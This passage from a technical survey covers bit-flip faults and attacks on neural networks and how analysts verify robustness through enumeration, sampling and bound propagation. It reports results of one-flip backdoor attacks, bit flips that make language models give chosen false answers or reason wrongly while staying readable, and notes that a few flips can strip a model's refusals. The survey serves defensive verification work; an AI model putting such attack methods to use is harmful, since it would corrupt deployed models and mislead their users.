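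A finite list of inputs removes much of the difficulty, because the analyst can write a separate condition for each input. The analyst copies the network once per input, puts the same unknown corruption in every copy, and requires every copy to fail. For an accuracy goal, each copy instead gets an unknown that is 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and these unknowns must add up to at least the chosen threshold. Either goal again takes a single search, but a list of 1,000 inputs makes the problem about 1,000 times as large.

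A short list of corruptions also makes checking easier. The small network has only 32 possible single flips, so an analyst can use an ordinary verifier to check, for each flip, whether any input in the region survives. Mixing "some" and "all" is a serious obstacle only when both the inputs and the corruptions are too numerous to list.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, look for the smallest weight change that moves chosen inputs in a finite list from one class to another while leaving the scores for all other inputs in the list exactly the same. For changes to a single layer, they derive a formula that assumes the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that nearby outputs can be traced back to unique values at that layer. With one input, the formula multiplies the required change in the layer's output by the layer's input and divides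 by the squared length of that input. Applied to the small network's output layer for (1, 1), it gives the previous section's distance of about 0.10.

However, sparing other inputs may be impossible. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) produce hidden values of (0, 1) and (0, 0.3). The second pair is 0.3 times the first, so the scores for (1, 0) are 0.3 times the scores for (1, 1), whatever the four output weights are. The two inputs therefore always get the same class, and no corruption of the output layer can change the class of only one of them. Evans and Tanner give the general condition for an exact solution to exist. The changes they consider are real numbers, so the formula does not identify bits to flip.

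### Fairness and backdoors as pairs of conditions

Zhang and colleagues say their definition can express safety, robustness, counterfactual fairness and the absence of backdoors. They concentrate on robustness, which the definition covers without changes. Some of the other properties need more work than their description suggests.

Counterfactual fairness requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, get the same answer. This requirement compares the outputs of two runs, whereas ψ describes the output of one. Suppose that input 1 of the small network is the protected attribute, so (0, 1) and (1, 1) must get the same class. The flip in the second weight violates this requirement because it moves only (0, 1) to class 2. The flip in the last weight moves both inputs to class 2, which makes both answers wrong but does not violate the requirement.

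The definition can express this if the analyst places two copies of the network side by side and treats the two people as one long input. φ requires the two halves of the input to agree except in the protected attribute, and ψ requires the two answers to match. Both copies must have the same corruptions, or the analysis will include impossible cases in which the corrupted network processes one person's data and the original processes the other's. Fairness between groups, such as equal acceptance rates, depends on counts over many people, so checking it requires a finite list of people.

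The definition can be used to rule out a backdoor but not to show that one exists. For a known trigger, φ can be the condition that the image carries the trigger, and ψ the condition that it keeps its correct class. If every image that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ under every allowed corruption, no backdoor with that trigger can work on those images. But a violation shows only that one triggered image is misclassified under one corruption, which might be an ordinary error. In a working backdoor, a single corruption sends nearly all triggered images to the attacker's class and leaves nearly all clean ones correctly classified.

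The trigger may also be unknown. The attack in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* selects the bit first, then designs a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding the altered weight. Testing a network against a prepared list of triggers would miss this attack. An analyst can instead let φ allow any pattern within a small patch of the image. The patch has to be small because a trigger covering the whole image could turn it into an image of something else, and a healthy network should then change its answer.

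### How many flips the narrower goals take

Researchers have reached several of these goals with few flips, at least when they could choose the bits. The one-flip backdoors in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* are one example. Guo and colleagues made language models give chosen false answers to two questions, one about the first president and one about the highest mountain. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, aimed to make language models answer wrongly in readable text. Their results include these:

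| Goal | Network and weights | Flips | Result | Effect to be kept small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | ResNet-18, 32-bit floats | 1 | 99.96% of triggered test images | Clean accuracy down 0.01 points |
| Hidden trigger | VGG-16, 32-bit floats | 1 | 99.35% of triggered test images | Clean accuracy down 0.16 points |
| Hidden trigger | ViT-B-16, 32-bit floats | 1 | 99.33% of triggered test images | Clean accuracy down 0.003 points |
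| Two chosen answers | Qwen3-8B, 8-bit integers | 4 | Both | 48% on trivia questions afterwards |
| Two chosen answers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 8-bit integers | 7 | Both | 52% on trivia questions afterwards |
| Two chosen answers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit integers | 13 | Both | 36% on trivia questions afterwards |
| Wrong but readable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit integers | 50 | Maths score down from 65.7% to 7.6% | Readability down from 66.0 to 63.0 out of 100 |
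| Wrong but readable | QwQ-32B, 8-bit integers | 50 | Maths score down from 94.7% to 9.1% | Readability down from 83.8 to 61.2 out of 100 |

The backdoor results are the most solid because the experiments measured both parts of the goal, attack success and clean accuracy, on full test sets of thousands of images. For quantized networks, Li et al. report an average success rate of 98.9% with one flip and an average loss of clean accuracy that rounds to zero. These results cover only the tested images, so they don't show that every possible triggered image reaches the attacker's class, but an attacker doesn't need that.

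*ROBBIN* (2026) objects that earlier backdoor studies mostly choose which bits to flip without accounting for the other bits that a real chip may flip at the same time. A collateral flip in an exponent or sign bit can wreck the network, and the trigger is then no longer hidden. The objection is weaker for a single flip than for many, because the attacker needs only one suitable cell, and *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* reports 22,918 flippable cells on two machines. Still, clean inputs must stay correct after all the flips that actually occur, including the unwanted ones.

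The evidence from *TFL* is narrower because success is defined by whether each model gave both chosen answers, not by a rate over many prompts. With bfloat16 weights, the attack took 7 flips on the DeepSeek model, 14 on Llama, and 3 or 4 on Qwen3-8B, where the paper's tables disagree.

The number of flips also depends heavily on which false answer the attack targets. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first president took one flip, while making it name "Sakiko", a Japanese given name, took eight. For the mountain question, Chimborazo took three flips and the invented "Mount Anon" took 14. An analyst who tests only one implausible false answer could therefore conclude that a model is much safer than it is.

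Guo and colleagues describe the damage to unrelated questions as minor, but their tables in *TFL* give no scores from before the attack. In *SilentStriker*, Xu and colleagues measured 70.9% on trivia questions for the intact 8-bit Qwen3-8B, compared with 48% after the attack in *TFL*. The two set-ups can't be identical, because the attacked model in *TFL* did better on maths than the intact model in *SilentStriker*. Comparing two attacks within *TFL* is more informative. With bfloat16 weights, Qwen3-8B scored 62% on trivia after the three flips for the mountain question alone and 49% after the single flip for the president question alone, so at least one of these attacks probably did noticeable harm elsewhere. To claim that other prompts stay right, an analyst needs a list of those prompts, their scores before the corruption, and a limit, set in advance, on how far the scores may fall.

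### Goals that need a judge

No formula defines readable text, so Xu and colleagues used two substitutes. One was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Their attack raised it from 19.5 to 60.4 for the 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while an earlier attack that made the model produce gibberish raised it to about 550,000. The other was a readability score from 0 to 100, obtained from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

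The scoring instructions told GPT-4o to be as generous as possible and to ignore whether the text was true, logical or coherent. Under these rules, meaningless text can score between 60 and 80 if it contains recognizable phrases. Some of the corrupted model's replies were plausible mistakes, such as naming Mauna Kea as the world's tallest mountain. Others would make a user suspicious at once. When asked for the boiling point of water, for example, the model rambled about wanting a simple answer and suggested 0.7 or 1.2 degrees.

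Even this lenient scoring recorded a large loss of readability for some models. On trivia questions, the score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 82.0 to 51.6. Whether the attack reached its full goal therefore depends on how strict the judge is. The drop in accuracy is easier to accept, although the maths and trivia tests gave credit only for exact matches and so marked a right answer in an unexpected form as wrong.

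Refusal is even harder to check. Guo and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, note that a small number of bit flips can make a language model stop refusing harmful requests. To search for every such corruption, an analyst would need an exact definition of refusal. A formula that tests for a phrase such as "I can't help" is not enough, because a reply can open with an apology and then comply, or appear to comply while giving nothing useful.

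Another model can judge whether each reply is harmful, but its mistakes add up over a wide search. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and the analyst tries 10,000 harmless corruptions on one prompt, about 100 of them will look like successful attacks. A person can recheck those 100, but won't see the harmful replies that the judge marked as harmless. The result also holds only for the sampled prompts. The goal "the network behaves harmfully" is therefore better scored on samples and reported with an error rate. An exhaustive search can check for any wrong class, a chosen wrong class or an output outside fixed limits over a whole region. It can also check for lost accuracy, a changed answer or a known trigger over a fixed list.

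An analyst worried about refusals can still use an exhaustive search to check a stricter condition, that the refusals stay the same word for word. The analyst lists prompts that the intact model refuses and sets the software to always choose the highest-scoring token. If no allowed corruption changes the top token at any step of these replies, the model still refuses every listed prompt under the stated corruption model. This check needs no judge. A failure does not show that the model has stopped refusing, because replacing one word with a synonym is enough to fail the check.

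## Enumerating every corruption and sampling when there are too many

Once an analyst has chosen a corruption model and an attack goal, the most direct search is to make each allowed corruption, run the network and check whether the goal was met. This method is sound and complete for a fixed list of inputs, because it tests every allowed corruption and reports only those that met the goal in an actual run, but it can require too many runs to be practical.

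### Counting the cases

Suppose a network has K weights of Q bits each, and a corruption changes exactly m of them, with between 1 and n flipped bits in each. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are C(K, m) ways to choose the weights, and C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n) ways to choose the bits within each one. Zhang and colleagues multiply these to get the total:

C(K, m) × (C(Q, 1) + C(Q, 2) + … + C(Q, n))^m

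If the attacker may also change fewer than m weights, the analyst adds the totals for each number of changed weights from 1 to m.

| Network | Weights changed | Flips in each | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weights of 4 bits | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 8 weights of 4 bits | 2 | 1 | 448 |
| 8,280 weights of 8 bits | 1 | 1 | 66,240 |
| 8,280 weights of 8 bits | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1,341,360 |
| 8,280 weights of 8 bits | 2 | 1 | 2.19 billion |
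| 8,280 weights of 8 bits | 3 | 1 | 48 trillion |
| 7 billion weights of 8 bits | 1 | 1 | 56 billion |
| 7 billion weights of 8 bits | 2 | 1 | 1.6 × 10²¹ |

The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues tested has 8,280 weights. If one run takes a millisecond, trying each flip on its own takes about a minute, trying every pair of flips in different weights takes 25 days, and trying every triple takes about 1,500 years. Faster hardware helps only a little, because allowing a second or third corrupted weight multiplies the number of runs by more than 20,000 each time.

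Testing every single-bit flip in a language model with 7 billion weights, at one second per case, would take one accelerator (a graphics card or similar chip) about 1,800 years. A company with 20,000 accelerators could finish in about a month, so the search is possible but extremely expensive. No one could test every pair of flips.

### All 32 flips of the small network

For the input (1, 1), the small network predicts class 1 with a margin of 1/7, or about 0.14. The next table gives the result of each single-bit flip, with the bits ordered from left to right.

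| Weight | Integer | Integer after each flip | Margin after each flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1, from input 1 | −7 | 1, −3, −5, −8 | 0.14 every time |
| Hidden neuron 1, from input 2 | −3 | 5, −7, −1, −4 | 0.14 every time |
| Hidden neuron 2, from input 1 | 3 | −5, 7, 1, 2 | 0.03, 0.20, 0.11, 0.13 |
| Hidden neuron 2, from input 2 | 7 | −1, 3, 5, 6 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 |
| Output 1, from hidden neuron 1 | −7 | 1, −3, −5, −8 | 0.14 every time |
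| Output 1, from hidden neuron 2 | 0 | −8, 4, 2, 1 | **−1**, 0.71, 0.43, 0.29 |
| Output 2, from hidden neuron 1 | 6 | −2, 2, 4, 7 | 0.14 every time |
| Output 2, from hidden neuron 2 | −1 | 7, −5, −3, −2 | **−1**, 0.71, 0.43, 0.29 |

Exactly two flips make the margin negative. They are the sign-bit flips in the two output weights that hidden neuron 2 feeds. One lowers the score of class 1 to −8/7, and the other is the flip in the last weight described earlier.

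Two bit flips together can do damage that neither does alone. Flipping the sign bits of both weights into hidden neuron 1 turns −7 into 1 and −3 into 5. The neuron's value then rises from 0 to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The scores become −0.6 and about 0.37, so the network predicts class 2. With only one of these flips, the neuron stays at 0 and the network's output doesn't change.

Of the 448 pairs in different weights, 57 change the class. In 55 of them, one of the two flips is already critical by itself. The other two pairs both switch on hidden neuron 1. One flips the two sign bits, and the other changes −7 to −3 and −3 to 5, which gives the neuron a value of 0.2. (Four more pairs produce a tie at 0, so counting ties as changes would bring the total to 61.) If an integrity check protected the two output weights with critical bits, no single flip in the remaining weights could change the class for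 this input, but either of these two pairs still could. A proof that the network withstands every single flip therefore doesn't guarantee that it withstands pairs.

### Campaigns that tried every bit

Researchers have tested every single-bit flip in networks with up to a few million bits. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), an early example, flipped every bit of eight small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The networks had between 21,840 and 85,670 parameters, stored as 32-bit floats, for a total of about 11.5 million flips. After each flip, the researchers measured accuracy on the full validation set of 10,000 images. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value.

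In seven of the eight networks, between 45% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. In the eighth, 99% were vulnerable. That network used a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through, whereas an ordinary ReLU sets them to zero, which masks many of the flips that drive a neuron far below zero.

Testing every corruption was too slow for larger networks. Hong and colleagues estimated that it would take about 942 days on their computing cluster for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters. For six networks that classify small colour photographs, they flipped only the exponent bits and used a tenth of the validation images. For five networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they flipped only the top exponent bit in 20,000 randomly chosen parameters and found that 41% to 49% of these parameters were vulnerable.

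The finding that about half of all parameters are vulnerable comes from enumeration for the digit networks and from sampling or partial tests for the rest. These methods are enough to establish the general pattern, because a random sample of 20,000 parameters measures such a common property to within about 0.7 percentage points, and ignoring the other bits can only make the figure too low. But the ImageNet tests do not provide a list of the harmful bits, which anyone trying to protect those bits would need.

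Abumandour produced such a map for three 8-bit networks, which recognize spoken commands, detect faulty machines by their noise, and detect people in pictures. They occupy 56, 270 and 325 kilobytes, so the largest has about 2.6 million bits. Most flips barely changed the accuracy, but a few short stretches of memory contained bits that could each make a network worse than random guessing. These stretches held the wider-format numbers mentioned earlier, such as biases, which make up about 2% to 4% of each network. Enumeration found them without a theory of which parameters mattered.

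The thesis also describes exhaustive tests of six networks with 32-bit floats, but for four of them it reports results for exactly 100,000 parameters. One of these four has 221,794 parameters, so the test covered less than half of them. For the two smallest networks, with 24,908 and 78,666 parameters, the results appear to cover every parameter.

A campaign can also cover every bit without covering every input. Abumandour used 1,000 of the 10,000 available test images for the photograph networks. If a flip causes an error on only one of the 10,000, the sample has a 90% chance of missing that image. This matters little if the attacker wants accuracy to collapse, but a great deal if the attacker wants one particular image misclassified.

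### Saving work without missing a case

An enumeration stays exhaustive if the analyst skips only calculations whose result is already certain. For example, a flipped weight has no effect on the layers before it, so the analyst can run the intact network once for each test input, store the activations of every layer, and start each corrupted run at the layer with the flipped weight. If all layers have the same number of weights and take the same time to run, this saves nearly half the computation in a deep network.

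In a fully connected layer the saving can be larger, because one weight affects only one neuron. The neuron's sum changes by the change in the weight times the activation that the weight multiplies. For an output weight, no other calculation is needed. In the small network, for example, the critical flip in the last weight raises output 2 by 8/7 × 1. Rounding may make the shortcut's result differ from that of a full run, so the analyst should rerun in full any case with a margin close to 0.

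If the neuron's value after ReLU is the same as before, the run can stop there, because nothing later will change. This is the case for all eight flips in the weights into hidden neuron 1. Another eight flips are in output weights that multiply hidden neuron 1, whose value is 0, so they need no calculation. The two rules cover half of the 32 cases. The second rule can fail with floating-point weights, because a flip can turn a weight into infinity, and infinity times 0 is "not a number".

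Some parameters don't affect the network's output for any input. Dropping them before the search saves time and prevents them from making the network look safer than it is. Among the ImageNet networks that Hong and colleagues tested, InceptionV3 had the lowest proportion of vulnerable parameters, at 41%, but it contained extra classifiers that are useful only during training. Removing these raised the proportion to 46.5%, close to that of the other networks.

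A flip that is harmless alone can be harmful as part of a pair. An analyst who removed the eight flips in hidden neuron 1 before searching for pairs would miss both of the new pairs found above. The analyst has to check again whether the neuron stays at 0 with both flips in place.

Testing a large change can also make it unnecessary to test smaller ones. For a given input, raising an output weight moves the score of its class in only one direction, so if the largest possible increase doesn't change the predicted class, no smaller increase will. BinFI, a fault-injection tool for activations, uses a similar idea to find harmful bits by binary search. The rule is exact for output weights but can fail for hidden weights, because later layers can move the margin in either direction and a larger change is sometimes less harmful than a smaller one.

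Another way to shrink the search is to test only exponent bits, as Hong and colleagues did for their larger networks, based on the observation that flips in other bits rarely cause a large loss of accuracy. The search is then no longer exhaustive, because even a mantissa flip might change the answer for an image whose margin is close to 0.

### Reusing proofs

If the goal covers an input region, the analyst needs a proof for each corrupted network instead of a single run. Zhang and colleagues measured how long this takes with DeepPoly, a verifier that computes bounds on a network's outputs. They allowed up to one, two or four bit flips in one parameter, and tested only 100 weights and at most 100 biases per layer. The proofs took about 73 GPU-hours for the 4-bit networks and 488 for the 8-bit ones. This difference closely follows the counting formula, which gives 29 cases for a 4-bit parameter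 and 206 for an 8-bit one, summed over the three settings, or about seven times as many.

Many of these proofs repeat the same steps, so a verifier can reuse parts of them. A common kind of verifier computes a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose it has proved that the network's answer is right whenever the values at some middle layer lie within certain ranges, which researchers call a template. If a later case's ranges at that layer fit inside the template, that case is safe and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

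For example, when the small network receives the input (1, 1), any single flip in the hidden weights leaves hidden neuron 1 at 0 and hidden neuron 2 between 0.2 and 1.4. With intact output weights, the margin is one-seventh of hidden neuron 2's value, so it is positive throughout this range. One proof therefore covers all 16 flips. The harmful pairs of flips in hidden neuron 1's weights fall outside the template because they make that neuron positive.

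Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates save time. For a network with L layers and a template after layer k, their cost model gives

speedup = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

Here ρ is the proportion of cases that fit inside a template, and c is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of the time needed without them. In a network with seven layers, a template after the third, and a c of 0.05, the verifier runs about 1.7 times as fast as it would without templates if 80% of the cases fit. If only 5% fit, it takes about 2% longer.

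Both outcomes occurred in their experiments, which used up to 750,000 cases per network. An earlier method that always placed templates after layers 2 and 3 made verification up to 1.91 times as fast for some networks but slowed it by 1% to 14% for others. Das and colleagues attribute much of the variation to neurons whose range includes both positive and negative numbers. The verifier has to approximate ReLU for these neurons, and each approximation loosens the later bounds. If these neurons differ from case to case, a template wide enough to cover every case will probably be too loose to prove anything.

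The tool FastCert first tries 200 cases per image, then decides where to put templates or whether to use them at all. It was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method on average, and at best 2.10 times as fast as using no templates. When templates could not help, it was only 1.6% slower on average.

These experiments changed image pixels, not weights, so the gains for bit flips are unknown. A template also covers only the layers after it, which the proof then skips, so it remains valid when a flip occurs in an earlier layer but not when the flip is in a skipped one. Even if the best result carried over to bit flips, halving the time per case would help little, because the number of cases grows more than 20,000-fold with each extra weight.

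### Estimating the proportion of harmful flips

When an enumeration would take too long, the analyst can flip randomly chosen bits, one per run, and estimate what proportion are harmful. Engineers call this statistical fault injection. The usual sample size comes from the formula that pollsters use for a finite population:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible flips and e is the acceptable error. For 95% confidence, t is 1.96. The analyst doesn't know the true proportion p in advance and usually sets it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For an error of one percentage point, the network with 66,240 possible flips needs a sample of 8,388 flips, and the model with 56 billion needs 9,604. The sample size hardly grows with the size of the network, which makes the method attractive for large models.

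Using information about the weights can reduce the number of runs further. *TreeFI* (2026) examines the stored values before the campaign begins, which takes no test data. It compares the resulting campaigns with conventional statistical ones:

| Network | Conventional campaign | *TreeFI* campaign |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, all layers | 753,050 flips, 14 h 34 min | 79,426 flips, 1 h 30 min |
| RepVGG-A0, 10 layers | 1,108,540 flips, 34 h 27 min | 62,063 flips, 1 h 55 min |
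| DeiT-Tiny, 6 layers | 310,446 flips, 100 h 55 min | 48,465 flips, 15 h 46 min |

The number of flips fell by a factor of 6 to 18, and the running time fell in proportion. The result is still an estimate, and it does not prove that no harmful flip exists.

For a model with 56 billion bits, an error of one percentage point is 560 million bits. A sample with that margin of error is nearly useless if harmful flips are rare, as they are when bits are flipped at random in the small language model OPT-125M. The analyst then needs a much larger sample and a different calculation. If a proportion p of all flips is harmful, the chance that n random flips are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n random flips have all been harmless, the analyst can be 95% confident that the harmful proportion is at most about 3/n.

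If three million flips are all harmless, as many as one bit in a million could therefore still be harmful, which is about 56,000 bits in the model with 7 billion weights. At one second per flip, the test would take one accelerator about 35 days. This limit is useful for accidental flips but much less reassuring against an attacker who can work out which bits are harmful, because the attacker may need only one of them.

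Sampling is especially inefficient at finding the last few harmful bits. In the small network, an analyst who tries 5 of the 32 flips at random has a 71% chance of missing both critical bits, and must try 25 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a model has a single critical bit among 56 billion, a 95% chance of finding it requires testing 95% of the bits.

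## Bounding the effect of corrupted activations

A bound covers a whole set of corruptions in one calculation, whereas enumeration and sampling handle them one at a time. Activations are the easiest part of a network to bound. If a fault changes the values leaving one layer but leaves every weight intact, the remaining layers process the changed values as they would any other input. The analyst can therefore treat those layers as a separate network and check whether any input in the allowed set changes its answer. If a connection skips past the faulty layer, the values it carries also count as inputs to the separate network. Researchers have built many verifiers for this kind of check because small changes to an image can fool an image network.

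Cutting the small network after its hidden layer leaves only the output weights. If h1 and h2 are the values of the two hidden neurons, the margin of class 1 over class 2 is

margin = (−13h1 + h2) / 7

For the input (1, 1), h1 is 0, h2 is 1 and the margin is 1/7. Suppose a corruption can change each value by up to e. The worst case raises h1 to e and lowers h2 to 1 − e, which gives a margin of (1 − 14e)/7, so the network still predicts class 1 for every e below 1/14, or about 0.071. If the corruption is instead limited by the Euclidean distance it moves the pair (h1, h2), the nearest tie is at a distance of 1/√(13² + 1²) = 1/√170, or about 0.077. Both bounds are exact because only a linear layer remains after the cut.

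The same calculation can cover an input region. If both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, h1 is still 0 but h2 can be as low as 0.5, so the limit on e halves to 1/28.

### Intervals and straight lines

When several layers follow the cut, the simplest method is interval propagation. It starts with an interval for each value at the cut and computes an interval for each neuron in the next layer. To find the upper limit of a neuron's sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of the incoming interval and each negative weight by the lower limit. To find the lower limit of the sum, it does the reverse. ReLU replaces any negative limit with 0, and the calculation repeats for the next layer.

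Suppose a corruption can move each number in the input (1, 1) by up to 0.5. Hidden neuron 1 then lies between −1.5 and −0.5 before ReLU, so it is always 0 afterwards. Hidden neuron 2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the margin is at least 0.5/7 = 1/14. Because this bound is positive, one pass is enough to prove that no corruption in the set changes the prediction from class 1.

Interval propagation ignores how values depend on each other, so its bounds become looser with depth. Suppose a layer computes a + b and a − b from two values that each lie between −1 and 1. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer repeats the operation, its outputs are 2a and 2b, which still lie between −2 and 2, but interval propagation gives −4 to 4. After ten such layers, the true limits are ±32 and the computed ones are ±1,024.

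Linear relaxation avoids this by keeping each neuron's bounds as formulas in the earlier values. Layers that only multiply and add then combine exactly, and the approximation is confined to the ReLUs. A ReLU needs approximating only if its input z can have either sign, and researchers call such a ReLU unstable. When z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, two straight lines enclose the output:

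αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, print the last denominator as u + l, but it must be u − l for the upper line to equal u at z = u.

For example, with the same a and b, the two neurons could compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b), and a later neuron could add them. Interval propagation limits each ReLU to 2 and the sum to 4. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper lines are (a + b + 2)/2 and (a − b + 2)/2. Adding them cancels b and leaves a + 2, which is at most 3 and so closer to the true maximum of 2.

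*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the usual procedure, known as CROWN or DeepPoly. An interval pass first identifies the unstable ReLUs. The program then works backwards from a score or margin, substituting the formula for each layer into the one after it. At an unstable ReLU, it uses the upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient. When it reaches the input, it inserts the worst allowed values. Running the same backward pass from intermediate layers first gives tighter values of l and u. Treating the margin as an extra last layer is better than bounding the two scores separately, because shared terms cancel.

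The bound also depends on α. In the example above, α = 0 gives the correct lower bound of 0 for the sum, while α = 1 gives 2a, which can be as low as −2. In other cases, a larger α is better. The α-CROWN refinement adjusts these slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. According to LeCates and Wu, it underlies the top two tools in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's verification competition. LeCates and Wu's tool, like other leading tools, uses floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

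The bounds still loosen with depth, because the slack from each unstable ReLU can make more of the later ones unstable. Tuning α cannot remove all of this slack. In the example, the two lines allow both ReLUs to be 1.5 when a = 1 and b = 0, although both are really 1. A joint limit that keeps the sum of the two ReLUs to at most 2 would rule this out. Computing joint limits for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz add them only for a few neurons that seem to cause the most slack. On networks that recognize handwritten digits, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems than the standard version and took 17% less time.

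### Finding critical bits by binary search

A bound doesn't show which activation bits are critical, and an analyst may want a list of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *BinFI*, used binary search to avoid testing every bit. They observed that most operations in a network are monotonic, so a larger input error produces a larger output error. If flipping one bit of an activation changes the network's answer, flipping a more significant bit should change it too.

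Suppose the value of hidden neuron 1 is represented by bits worth 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. For the input (1, 1) the value is 0, and class 2 wins if it rises above 1/13. The search first flips the middle bit, worth 1/8, and class 2 wins. It then flips the 1/32 bit alone and the 1/16 bit alone, and class 1 wins both times. After three runs, the search has established that the four largest bits are critical and the other three are not. It treats the bits that are 0 and the bits that are 1 separately, because flipping them moves the value in opposite directions.

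Chen and colleagues tested eight machine-learning models, including two that steer cars, with ten inputs each. With 32-bit numbers, BinFI needed about 20% as many runs as a full enumeration. It found 99.56% of the critical bits on average, and 99.63% of the bits it reported were critical. Random injection with the same number of runs found about 19% of the critical bits. For VGG16, the comparison covers only the first 100 values in each tested operation, because a full enumeration of one operation on one image would have taken more than 276,000 hours.

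The search can miss critical bits when an error reaches the output by two paths, which can happen in networks with connections that skip layers. Chen and colleagues give the example of an error x whose effect is 2·max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0). An error of 2 has no effect, so the search skips all smaller errors, but an error of 0.5 changes the output by −0.5. The tool also does badly on AlexNet, an older image network, if it includes local response normalization, which scales each value by the size of its neighbours. Only 76.4% of the bits reported for that network were critical.

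BinFI is therefore not sound, and the small percentage of critical bits it misses can be a large number. In a steering network from Nvidia, where an error of more than 5 degrees counted as harmful, the full enumeration found about 2.27 million critical bits across the ten inputs, of which BinFI missed about 10,000.

*TreeFI* also relies on the link between a value and the effect of a bit flip for its smaller sampling campaigns. It uses regression trees to divide each layer's values into ranges within which flipping a given bit has similar effects, then samples from these ranges.

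### Keeping activations within their usual range

A flip in a leading bit can make an activation far larger than any value the network normally computes. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a tool that records the largest output of each ReLU layer on about a fifth of the training data, then makes the network replace any larger output with that maximum.

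It also limits operations that follow a ReLU and cannot exceed its range, such as max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Suppose a ReLU's output never exceeds 10, and a fault in the pooling step after it turns a 2 into 1,026. Limiting the pooling step to 10 as well reduces the corrupted value to 10. If the next limit were instead at a later ReLU with a maximum of 1,000, the value would only be reduced to 1,000, which is much more likely to change the network's answer.

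In tests with random single-bit flips, the limits reduced the average share of flips that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44% across six image classifiers. The share that caused a harmful steering error fell from 24.98% to 0.49% for a steering network from Comma.ai, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% for one from Nvidia. The limits added about 0.5% to the arithmetic and didn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The tests left out faults in the last layer, where limits don't help because the values feed directly into the answer.

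These results come from samples, so they don't prove that every harmful flip has been eliminated. In LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, no harmful flips remained among the 5,000 sampled, but by the 3/n rule up to 0.06% of all flips could still be harmful. Range limits still help anyone who wants a proof, because they confine a corrupted activation to a finite interval that a verifier can work with.

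Whether the proof then succeeds depends on how wide the usual range is. If the small network's inputs always lie between 0 and 1, hidden neuron 1 is always 0, so its limit is 0, which removes any corruption that occurs before the limit is applied. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, the neuron reaches 1 for the input (−1, −1), so its limit must be 1. Then, for the input (1, 1), corrupting the neuron to any value between 1/13 and 1 is harmful and stays within the limit. Most damage from random flips comes from huge values, which the limit removes, but an attacker can choose a value inside the normal range.

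### Attention, softmax and normalization

Language models are transformers, a type of network that is much harder to bound. In a transformer's attention layers, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The network multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. An operation called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values.

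The attention scores are hard to bound because a corruption can affect both numbers in a product. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, then qk is at most q − k + 1 and also at most k − q + 1. When q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, and these bounds give 3 and −1. When q = −1 and k = 1, the product is again −1, but the bounds give −1 and 3. An earlier verifier always used the same bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses an adjustable mixture of the two and tunes it the way α-CROWN tunes its slopes.

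The tests used models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. The corruption changes the list of numbers that represents one word, an activation that enters the first attention layer. The new method did about as well as the earlier one on models with one layer, but with six layers it proved that the answer stays the same for changes up to 3.6 times as large. For TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, the changes could be up to about 2.7 times as large.

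A verifier gets loose bounds on softmax if it bounds the numerator and denominator separately. With two tokens whose scores lie between −1 and 1, this method bounds each weight between 0.07 and 3.7, although the true range is 0.12 to 0.88. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the exact minimum of the weighted average of the tokens' values when the verifier knows only an interval for each score. At the minimum, the tokens with the smallest values have their highest possible scores, and the rest have their lowest. The verifier only has to find the dividing point, so K tokens require K + 1 checks instead of 2ᴷ.

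Their results on small image transformers show both the gain and how much remains unproved:

| Task | Change allowed per pixel | Proved safe with CROWN | Proved safe with exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| All ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
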